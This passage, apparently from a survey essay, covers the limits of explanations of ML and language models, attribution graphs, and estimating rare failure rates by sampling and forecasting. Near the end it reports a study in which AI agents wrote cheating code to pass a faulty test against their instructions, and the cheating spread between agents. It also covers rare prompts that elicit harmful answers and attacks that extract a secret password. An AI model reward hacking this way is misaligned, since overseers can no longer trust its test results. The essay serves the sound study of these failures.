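The regions can be very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of data lying on three nested hollow spheres with almost the same radius, where a case is equally likely to lie on any of the three. The model answers "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two. In two dimensions the spheres are circles. A short stretch of a circle is nearly straight, so a straight line can separate the outer circle from the middle one over a short distance, but over a longer distance the circles curve away from the line.

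As the number of dimensions grows, a region small enough to look flat contains much less of the data. In *d* dimensions, a linear explanation of any case on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least one-sixth or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data. In 20 dimensions, an explanation with a lower loss therefore covers at most about one case in 1.2 billion. An auditor would need on the order of a billion cases to expect one other case in the same region.

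A credit model might well have 20 inputs. With 40, the same formula gives one case in four billion billion, and a service that received 2.5 billion cases a day would take more than four million years to collect that many. The formula is for data that lies on a sphere, which applicants' data does not. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can be large enough to audit when the data is a table with few columns. But they expect explanations of images to be extremely local, because a heat map for one photograph would hardly ever be a useful guide to another.

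### What an honest explanation rules out

Suppose the bank is honest and its software computes every explanation perfectly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what the refused applicant could then conclude about the model's other decisions.

She starts with every model she thinks the bank might be using, given what she knows. She might know, for example, that the model is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The bank's refusal rules out all the trees that would have accepted her. The explanation then rules out those that would have refused her but produced a different explanation.

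Günther and colleagues call an explanation of a decision about one applicant informative if it also narrows down how the model might treat other people. More precisely, if we pick some other applicants at random, there must be a chance that the explanation rules out some pattern of decisions about them that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, since it is enough to rule out one pattern among people almost identical to the first applicant. The most popular explanation methods still fail to meet it if the model could be complicated enough.

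| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if people know that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Any smooth function | The slope cannot change faster than a certain rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree asks at most a certain number of questions |
| Anchors that hold less than 100% of the time | A decision tree of any depth | The tree asks at most a certain number of questions |
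| Counterfactuals that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any smooth function | The tree asks at most a certain number of questions |

The result is easiest to see for gradients, which measure how steeply a model's score rises or falls at a single point. A formula might score applicants along a straight line, with added wiggles too small to matter to anyone's score. At the point where one applicant sits, a wiggle can slope steeply up or down, so she could know that slope perfectly and still not know whether the line as a whole rises or falls.

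SHAP averages over many combinations of inputs, but its values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A deep enough tree can treat those cases differently from all others. Günther and colleagues prove that this is a problem even for additive models, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution to the score relative to the average. The applicant could learn exactly what her income of £31,204 contributed without learning anything about what an income of £31,205 would contribute.

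Counterfactuals are risky for a similar reason. If the bank tells her that it would have accepted her with debts of 35% of income, she might cut them to 34% and find that a complicated model refuses her again. She could draw a firmer conclusion if cutting them to 35% were the smallest change that reversed the decision, because the model would then have to refuse everyone who differed less from her original application. However, the software that finds counterfactuals usually searches for a small change that reverses the decision, without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. An anchor that holds 100% of the time is also informative, because the model makes the same decision for everyone the anchor covers.

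These negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. For anchors, this assumes that their regions do not overlap. If the bank's model could be a tree of any depth, publishing SHAP explanations for ten million applicants would still leave every pattern of decisions about next year's applicants possible. Each explanation restricts the model only on a small part of the data, and a complicated model can do anything elsewhere. Günther and colleagues cite earlier support from Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, whose 2024 impossibility theorems showed that methods for assigning importance to inputs often fail to test properties of a model.

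These results are less damaging than they sound, because the definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. For example, an anchor might correctly give "refuse" for 95% of the applicants in its region. If 1,000 of those applicants were picked at random, all of them could belong to the other 5%, so the anchor is uninformative under the definition. But anyone who knew the anchor would expect about 950 refusals and would almost certainly be close.

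Ordinary observations have the same limitation. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even a million observed decisions do not rule out any possibility for the next one. But a random sample of decisions does support a statistical estimate of how often the model fails, however complicated the model is. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a collection of explanations could support similar probabilistic conclusions.

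They also think that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding faults, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For example, the explanations of the wolf and husky classifier generalised well because the classifier relied on one simple cue, the presence of snow.

The applicant therefore needs some assurance that the model is simple, in addition to her explanation. A decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions can sort applicants into at most eight groups, so learning about one group reveals something about the whole tree. The theorems cover tables of data rather than text, but nobody has a comparable limit on the complexity of a large language model. Lindsey's remark that alignment training often generalises poorly is also a reason to doubt that a model's behaviour in one context predicts its behaviour in another.

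### Tracing one prompt through a language model

Mechanistic interpretability has an advantage over LIME and SHAP because researchers can examine the model's weights and internal activity. But one of its most detailed methods, the attribution graph, still explains one prompt at a time. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from a prompt to its next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

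The researchers first train a second network to imitate the layers of neurons that process information at each token. This network uses features instead of neurons, and for Haiku it had 30 million of them. They call the model with this network in place of the original neurons a replacement model. In a test on a smaller model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding easy prompts on which the original was very confident.

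A replacement that is right half the time cannot explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. At every token and layer, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the original neurons' output and the replacement's. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only for that prompt.

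Researchers next calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the final output. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of these connections. Software removes the weakest, typically leaving a tenth of the features and other items in the graph, which still explain about 80% of the behaviour the full graph explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

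The graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows the route through "Texas" described earlier and a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by suppressing the "Texas" features in the original model and activating the "California" features they had found using a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the "Texas" step affects the answer.

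An error term affects the output just as a feature does, but researchers cannot say what concept it represents or what caused it. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, about 61% of the influence on the output goes back to the prompt, and the other 39% starts at error terms.

Explanations can be much less complete for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, with scrambled letters and oddly placed capitals. Haiku refused, but they could not trace why, because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. They suggest that the imitation does badly on text so unlike typical prompts. This is a serious weakness when a model is in mass use, because people might expect rare failures on exactly such inputs.

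The corrected replacement may also reach the right output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, a formula that matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate farther from it. When they made the same change to the internal activity of both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more over further layers. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's terms, the region where the replacement is guaranteed to match the model contains a single prompt.

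### Why only a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The others failed partly because of error terms and partly because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it picked B because something had marked B as correct. The graph left out the interesting part, which was how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

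The graphs also show only active features, although a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature has been switched off. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up about an unfamiliar person, researchers would need to pick out the "can't answer" features from tens of millions of inactive ones and find out why they were inactive.

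Researchers picked the prompts, so the results don't show that the method covers a quarter of what people ask Claude. Lindsey and colleagues call their published examples a biased sample of cases in which the method worked. Even those examples show only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic wrote in a summary of the work that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts.

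The poems that Lindsey and colleagues studied show how hard it can be to generalise from a successful case. When the model Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" became active before it started the second line. Suppressing them changed the line, so Haiku seems to have planned its rhyme. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they investigated, but someone who had traced only this couplet might have predicted that Haiku plans all its rhymes. The graphs do not show whether Haiku sometimes doesn't plan or whether the imitation of it used to produce them lacks some of the features it plans with.

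Some mechanisms seem to be widely shared. The features Haiku uses to add numbers in arithmetic problems are also active in very different contexts that require addition, and some features respond to the same concept in several languages. Explaining one shared mechanism could therefore help explain many prompts at once. Lindsey and colleagues think there may be more sharing than they found, because the imitation sometimes splits one concept into several features.

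Other groups have since built attribution graphs for models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and have reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Researchers may also be able to avoid some of the errors that come from imitation by tracing circuits directly through a model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that these circuits can be as sparse as those built from learned features.

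Explanations that include more of a model's computation are often harder to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier project in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model.

Time also limits how many cases people can explain. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that, for models with up to 14 billion weights, a computer can calculate the graph for one prompt in seconds to a minute or two. But Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture. At that rate, reading graphs for 10,000 prompts would take one person at least five years of full-time work. In mid-2025, ChatGPT received 10,000 messages about every third of a second.

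Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so a search that found no problem should reduce concern about a model's safety only slightly.

### Predicting what the model will do next

We can test whether an explanation generalises by using it to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs and then running the model on them. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how models change during training, warns that checking an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism would still work but likely shortcuts would not. For example, someone who thinks a classifier recognises wolves by their shape could show it photographs of wolves on grass instead of snow.

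*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports a small test of this kind, run in November 2026. The model being explained, Tev1-0.8B, reads a text and gives a probability for each allowed answer. Delaunay gave it notes about patients with minor complaints and an artificial rule. Under an "or" rule, the model should classify a case as an emergency if the note contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". An "and" rule required both.

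Four other models then tried to predict Tev1-0.8B's decisions on 55 notes, given the notes but not the rules. Without explanations, they were right 75% to 82% of the time. SHAP explanations barely helped, with accuracy of 80% to 82%.

SHAP did not help much because it gives two code words equal credit whether the rule requires both words or only one. This would also matter to the refused applicant. Suppose SHAP attributes her refusal equally to her debts and her missed payments. Paying off her debts will be enough if the bank refuses people only when both are bad, but she will still be refused if the bank refuses people when either is bad.

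Delaunay therefore added information about how pairs of words work together. The interaction between two words is *v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(∅), where *v*(*a*, *b*) is the model's emergency score when both words are present, *v*(*a*) and *v*(*b*) are its scores with only one, and *v*(∅) is its score with neither. If the score is 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it does not, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for "and", and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for "or".

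Two of the four predictors improved to 98% and 96% once they also had the sign of the interaction. The better one had previously been wrong on all ten notes that contained only one of the two words in an "and" rule, and it now got all ten right. But the third predictor improved only from 82% to 84%, and the fourth did no better than with SHAP alone. The same explanation can therefore help one reader predict new cases and barely help another.

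This is evidence that an explanation can generalise when it contains the right information. But the test was about the easiest one could design, because the rules were short, Delaunay knew what they were, and the notes followed the same patterns. There were only 55 of them, all for one small model, and a chatbot's behaviour rarely depends on something as simple as two code words.

Predictors' scores without an explanation matter as much as their scores with one. If Delaunay had reported only that predictors with SHAP explanations were right about 80% of the time, the explanations would have looked quite useful. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) applies the same idea to explanations of features. Researchers often score these by having a language model read the explanation and predict how active the feature will be at each word in a text. The paper compares these scores with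 those of simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the text, such as always predicting activity at the same position. An explanation deserves credit only for how much it improves on such a rule's score.

A test must also be able to show that an explanation is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this criticism of the tool described earlier, which turns a model's internal activity into English. The paper argues that researchers need to use a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" to predict what would happen if they changed the model's activity, and then check those predictions.

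*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, sets out four checks for a claim that certain components produce a behaviour:

- Disabling the components should damage the behaviour more than disabling the same number of random ones.
- The components should preserve much of the behaviour when researchers replace the activity of everything else with reference values.
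- Swapping the components' activity between two inputs should change the output to match, as when "California" replaced "Texas".
- Unrelated behaviours should mostly stay the same.

A circuit could pass all four checks on one set of prompts and still play no part in the model's answers to others, so researchers need to repeat the checks on new kinds of input. They seldom have such broad evidence. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition designed to fill part of this gap, tests whether interpretability can distinguish a model that solves hard reasoning problems by a stable method from one whose strategy fails when the problem is changed.

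### Better access and narrower claims

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's limit applies to an auditor who has to wait for cases to arrive. An auditor who can run the bank's model can instead make a thousand slightly different versions of one applicant's file, run them all, and see whether the explanation's rule gives the same decisions as the model. She needs to keep the altered files realistic, but she no longer needs a billion letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model.

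Access to the weights can help even more, because it makes verified explanations and compact proofs possible, though so far mainly for small networks.

Better access to a model makes it easier to check whether an explanation is accurate, but the explanation may still cover very few cases. If the region each explanation covers contained at most one case in 1.2 billion, covering every case would take at least 1.2 billion explanations, even if all of them were perfect. An explanation can cover many cases only if the model follows a simple rule over a large region, and better access does not create such a rule.

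A more modest approach is to state which cases an explanation covers and test it on cases that were not used to produce it. The bank's analysts might claim that, among applicants paid in pounds, the model refuses anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income and who has missed two payments. They could then test this claim on files they had set aside. If a third of applicants met these conditions, the analysts would know that their explanation did not cover the other two-thirds.

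An explanation can also make the testing more efficient. Someone who suspects that the model ignores currencies can write files with income in yen instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

An explanation can pass these tests and still omit something rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, argues that a useful explanation must be faithful, readable and broad enough to apply beyond the examples that produced it. These aims conflict, because the simplest way to make an explanation readable is to leave out variables that seldom matter. The book warns that the omitted variables may matter on rare inputs. Cases set aside at random are unlikely to reveal the omission, because they will contain few or none of those inputs.

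The scope of an explanation is also much harder to state for a chatbot. The bank can easily tell which applicants are paid in pounds, but a developer who has explained how a model handles "ordinary medical questions" has to decide whether that includes a question in Burmese, one asked halfway through a long conversation about something else, or one that a worried parent has phrased as a joke. Without knowing which messages the explanation covers, nobody can calculate what share of real use it applies to.

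## What people can learn by checking a small sample of outputs

People can estimate how often a model fails by picking some of its outputs at random, reading them and counting the failures. They don't need to work out which messages an explanation covers.

Suppose a chatbot produces a billion outputs a day, and one in a million is a failure, such as dangerous medical advice. That makes 1,000 failures a day. The developer hires readers who each check one output a minute for eight hours, or 480 a day. These figures are made up, but a billion outputs a day is realistic for a popular chatbot.

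A thousand readers would see 480,000 outputs a day, which is 0.048% of the total. Reading everything would take about 2.1 million people. If one output in a million is a failure, the day's sample would contain 0.48 failures on average and would have about a 38% chance of containing at least one (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^480,000). On most days, the readers would find nothing wrong while 1,000 users received dangerous advice.

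### Estimating a rate and catching each failure

Checking a small sample catches almost no failures, because each one has only about a one in 2,083 chance of reaching a reader. The readers would take about two days, on average, to find their first failure, and by then about 2,100 would have occurred. Finding one can still be valuable, because a fix applies to every instance, but the developer would not know who had received the other failures.

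Estimating the failure rate is much easier. If one output in a million is a failure, an output picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being a failure, whether the chatbot produced a billion outputs that day or a trillion. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on how many outputs people read, and hardly at all on what share of the total that is. The outputs also come from real use, so there is no test for the model to detect.

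Suppose the readers check *n* outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. By convention, statisticians often rule out any failure rate that would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. Setting *e*^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the readers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

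| Clean outputs read | Failure rate is below | Time for 1,000 readers | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 minutes | up to 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 hours | up to 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | just over 6 days | up to 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1.7 years | up to 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 17 years | up to 1 |

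Three million outputs without a failure would support the claim that the chatbot fails less than once in a million outputs. The chatbot in the example would probably not pass this test, because it would produce about three failures on average in that many outputs. A chatbot ten times as reliable would still produce at least one failure about a quarter of the time.

For a minor fault, such as a wrong date, a failure rate below one in a million is more than good enough. If one failure could be a catastrophe, the developer needs a much lower rate. The last row of the table shows that establishing one would take 17 years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model many times.

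### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Critical aircraft software may be allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that one copy of a program that just met this standard would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

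Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether testers could extrapolate from how much a program improves with each fix. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

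*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least that safe, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, as the rule of three gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

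Estimating a rate takes far more evidence than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At human drivers' death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. By the same formula, estimating the chatbot's failure rate to within 20% would require 96 failures. To find that many, readers would have to check 96 million outputs, which would take a thousand of them 200 days.

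Mass use gives chatbots one advantage over aircraft and cars, a billion trials a day, but there are too few people to judge the results. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers must decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

### What a clean record predicts

Someone who knows that the failure rate is probably below one in a million may still want to know whether anything will go wrong tomorrow. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a person who begins with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. That person should conclude that the probability of it running for another *t* hours without a failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which gives it an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours.

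The same formula applies to outputs. After three million clean outputs, there is a 50% chance that the next three million will also be clean, but only about a 0.3% chance that all of the next day's billion outputs will be.

People who begin with an opinion about a system can reach stronger conclusions, but most of their confidence comes from that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. That person would essentially have to believe this before starting the test.

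Explanations could contribute a great deal to warranted trust by reducing the amount of testing needed. If engineers understood a model as well as they understand a bridge, they could justify strong confidence in it before testing, and a modest test would then be enough. But Littlewood and Strigini insist that such confidence needs a scientific foundation, and current explanations of large language models leave out too much to provide one for rare failures.

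A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a way of building systems has succeeded all *n* times, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If five model versions have all met the required standard, the chance that the sixth will is about 86%. This estimate assumes that the sixth is similar to the others, but developers release new versions because they differ from earlier ones.

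### What can make the estimate wrong

The rule of three relies on two assumptions that can easily be false: that the outputs people read are a random sample of the outputs they care about, and that people recognise a failure when they see one.

The chatbot's failure rate can change with how people use it, even if the model stays the same. Suppose it fails on one in every thousand questions about tax. In November, when one output in 2,000 is about tax, it has 500 such failures a day. In April, when one output in 50 is about tax, it has 20,000. The people who checked November's outputs counted correctly, but their count doesn't apply to April. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system likewise differs greatly from one site to another.

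Changing the model also makes the old sample less useful. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no limit on how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They think the only way to be confident in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. A developer who updates a chatbot every month would have to restart this long run after each update.

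Failures can be clustered in time. An average of a thousand a day could mean 365,000 on one day of the year and none on the others, perhaps because of a faulty update. Readers who checked three million outputs over six days would have less than a 2% chance of including that day.

Failures can also cluster within conversations. If the readers check three million outputs in whole conversations of 20 outputs each, they check only 150,000 conversations. If a conversation that goes wrong tends to go wrong throughout, the readers have effectively made only 150,000 independent checks, and a clean result shows only that fewer than one conversation in 50,000 goes wrong.

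An average can also hide failures clustered among a small group of users. Suppose 10,000 of the billion outputs are in one uncommon language and include all 1,000 failures. Speakers of that language would be using a chatbot that fails 10% of the time, but the day's random sample would include about five of their outputs. Reading 300 outputs in that language would reveal the problem within hours, but the developer would have to think to check that language separately.

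If readers notice only half of the failures they see, they need six million clean outputs instead of three million to support the same claim. If they cannot recognise a kind of failure at all, such as a plausible error in advanced chemistry, reading more outputs will not help. A reader with one minute for each output will probably miss many errors that an expert could find in an hour.

Readers also flag good outputs by mistake. If they do this for one good output in 10,000, a day's sample will produce 48 false alarms and, on average, about half of one real failure. Somebody then has to examine every flagged output more carefully, because otherwise the developer would conclude that the failure rate was about a hundred times its true value.

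### When instances influence each other

Separate copies of a model can also affect one another, especially when they are agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems whose automatic tests included a faulty one. Correct code would fail that test, and the only way to pass it was to write code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent therefore had to accept a failed test or report the fault.

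When copies of one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put copies with the same weights in teams with a shared record of teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat every time. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other differences between the two groups could partly explain this gap, but cheating also spread in Vaid's smaller experiments, which changed only what the agents saw.

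Testing these agents one at a time would therefore have badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams. Sampling outputs from the teams themselves would give a better estimate, but the sample is less informative when failures spread. If one agent's cheating leads 80 others to cheat, those 81 failures are closer to one independent event than to 81. Ten thousand outputs from a single network might show no cheating because no agent in that network had started.

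Reviewers may also catch a failure too late to stop it spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents helped more, keeping cheating in the networks down to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%.

The results don't show that cheating spreads this way in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat get accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

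Cheating could also begin without a planted example. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68. A developer rewording instructions could change a failure rate this much by accident.

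### Asking the same question many times

Reading real outputs can reveal a failure only after it has happened to someone. Developers can run the model on test prompts before release, but most safety tests use each prompt only once or a few times. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so it might refuse a dangerous request once and help with it on the thousandth attempt.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from electronics, where engineers stress components to make hidden faults appear sooner. Broadwater asks a model the same question repeatedly, varying the randomness of its answers, and counts the failures. Models with similar scores on an ordinary test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated questioning. Broadwater warns that if the answers are correlated, treating them as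 independent will make the estimates look more precise than they are.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated this on a larger scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. When the models chose the most probable words, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

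Some of this increase may be due to errors by the AI judge that decided which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer after 10,000 attempts, even if the model never gave one. Measuring a very rare failure therefore requires a judge that makes mistakes even more rarely. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible, but the differences between models suggest that the judge's errors do not explain the whole increase.

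Small changes in wording also had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was less than one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when one rewrite asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". This was the worst of the 25 versions, but with millions of users, someone will probably find the worst version by chance.

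### Forecasting the worst of many queries

If a few queries are much more dangerous than the rest, developers need to know how bad the worst one will be among far more queries than they can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test, because a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a failure is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

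Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as they test more queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, which is roughly what we should expect from the worst of *n* queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions −log *Q*(*n*) may follow a power law:

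−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *A* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *A* and *k* depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of query. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *Q* by the same fraction. Jones and colleagues find the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten highest results, after taking logarithms twice.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If *Q* is the worst query's chance of causing a failure, −log₁₀ *Q* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For 10,000 queries, it should be about 2.67, which is a chance of about 1 in 460. For 100,000, it should be about 1.78, which is a chance of about 1 in 60. The developer can expect a failure if many people use the worst of those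 100,000 queries, even though nobody has seen one.

A model can also be dangerous even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, by combining results for ordinary queries with their forecasts for the worst ones.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell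 curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a generous margin, but some forecasts missed by much more. The average error in the main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because this takes much less computation than finding the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

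The method assumes that test queries and real-world queries come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had measured. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, though they think the method could be extended to real deployments with only slightly more extrapolation.

### When the worst queries are of a different kind

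Later work gives reason for caution about extrapolating that far. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Such errors can occur when a test is missing a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 is an attack that a computer has optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 will usually contain two or three. If the 44 prompts include no attacks, a forecast based on them describes only the ordinary prompts, however carefully somebody fits the line.

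The bank would have the same problem if it tested its model on 1,000 files and none showed foreign income. The riskiest files in pounds might fall on a perfectly straight line without helping the bank predict how the model would handle a file in yen. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method of forecasting from common inputs can work if those inputs carry little information about rare ones.

They therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents real use. They make a forecast from the small set, compare it with the worst results in the large one, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. It reduced the error by a factor of 14 in a second task, where an agent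 had to cross a grid without stepping on traps.

A model could become more predictable by becoming consistently worse. In a version of the password experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main method, Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by letting an input influence training only when that would lower the input's risk. With this safeguard, the worst risks fell along with the forecast error.

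This approach is unusual because the developer makes the model easier to judge from a small sample instead of looking for a better way to judge it. But the largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion weights. They also warn that training a model to score well on a measure of risk can make the measure less trustworthy, so they recommend checking the model in other ways afterwards. The training also needs examples of the rare kinds of input, so a developer who has never thought of foreign income cannot train the model to behave predictably when it appears.

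### Making failures common enough to count

Another way to estimate the rate of a rare failure is to deliberately make it more common in a test, then correct for the difference. Suppose one file in 10,000 shows income in yen, and the bank's model misjudges all of these files and no others. A random sample of 1,000 files would probably contain none. The analysts could instead test 1,000 files, half of them in yen, and find about 500 failures. Files in yen are 5,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so the analysts divide the failure rate by 5,000. The estimate is (500/1,000) × (1/5,000), or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

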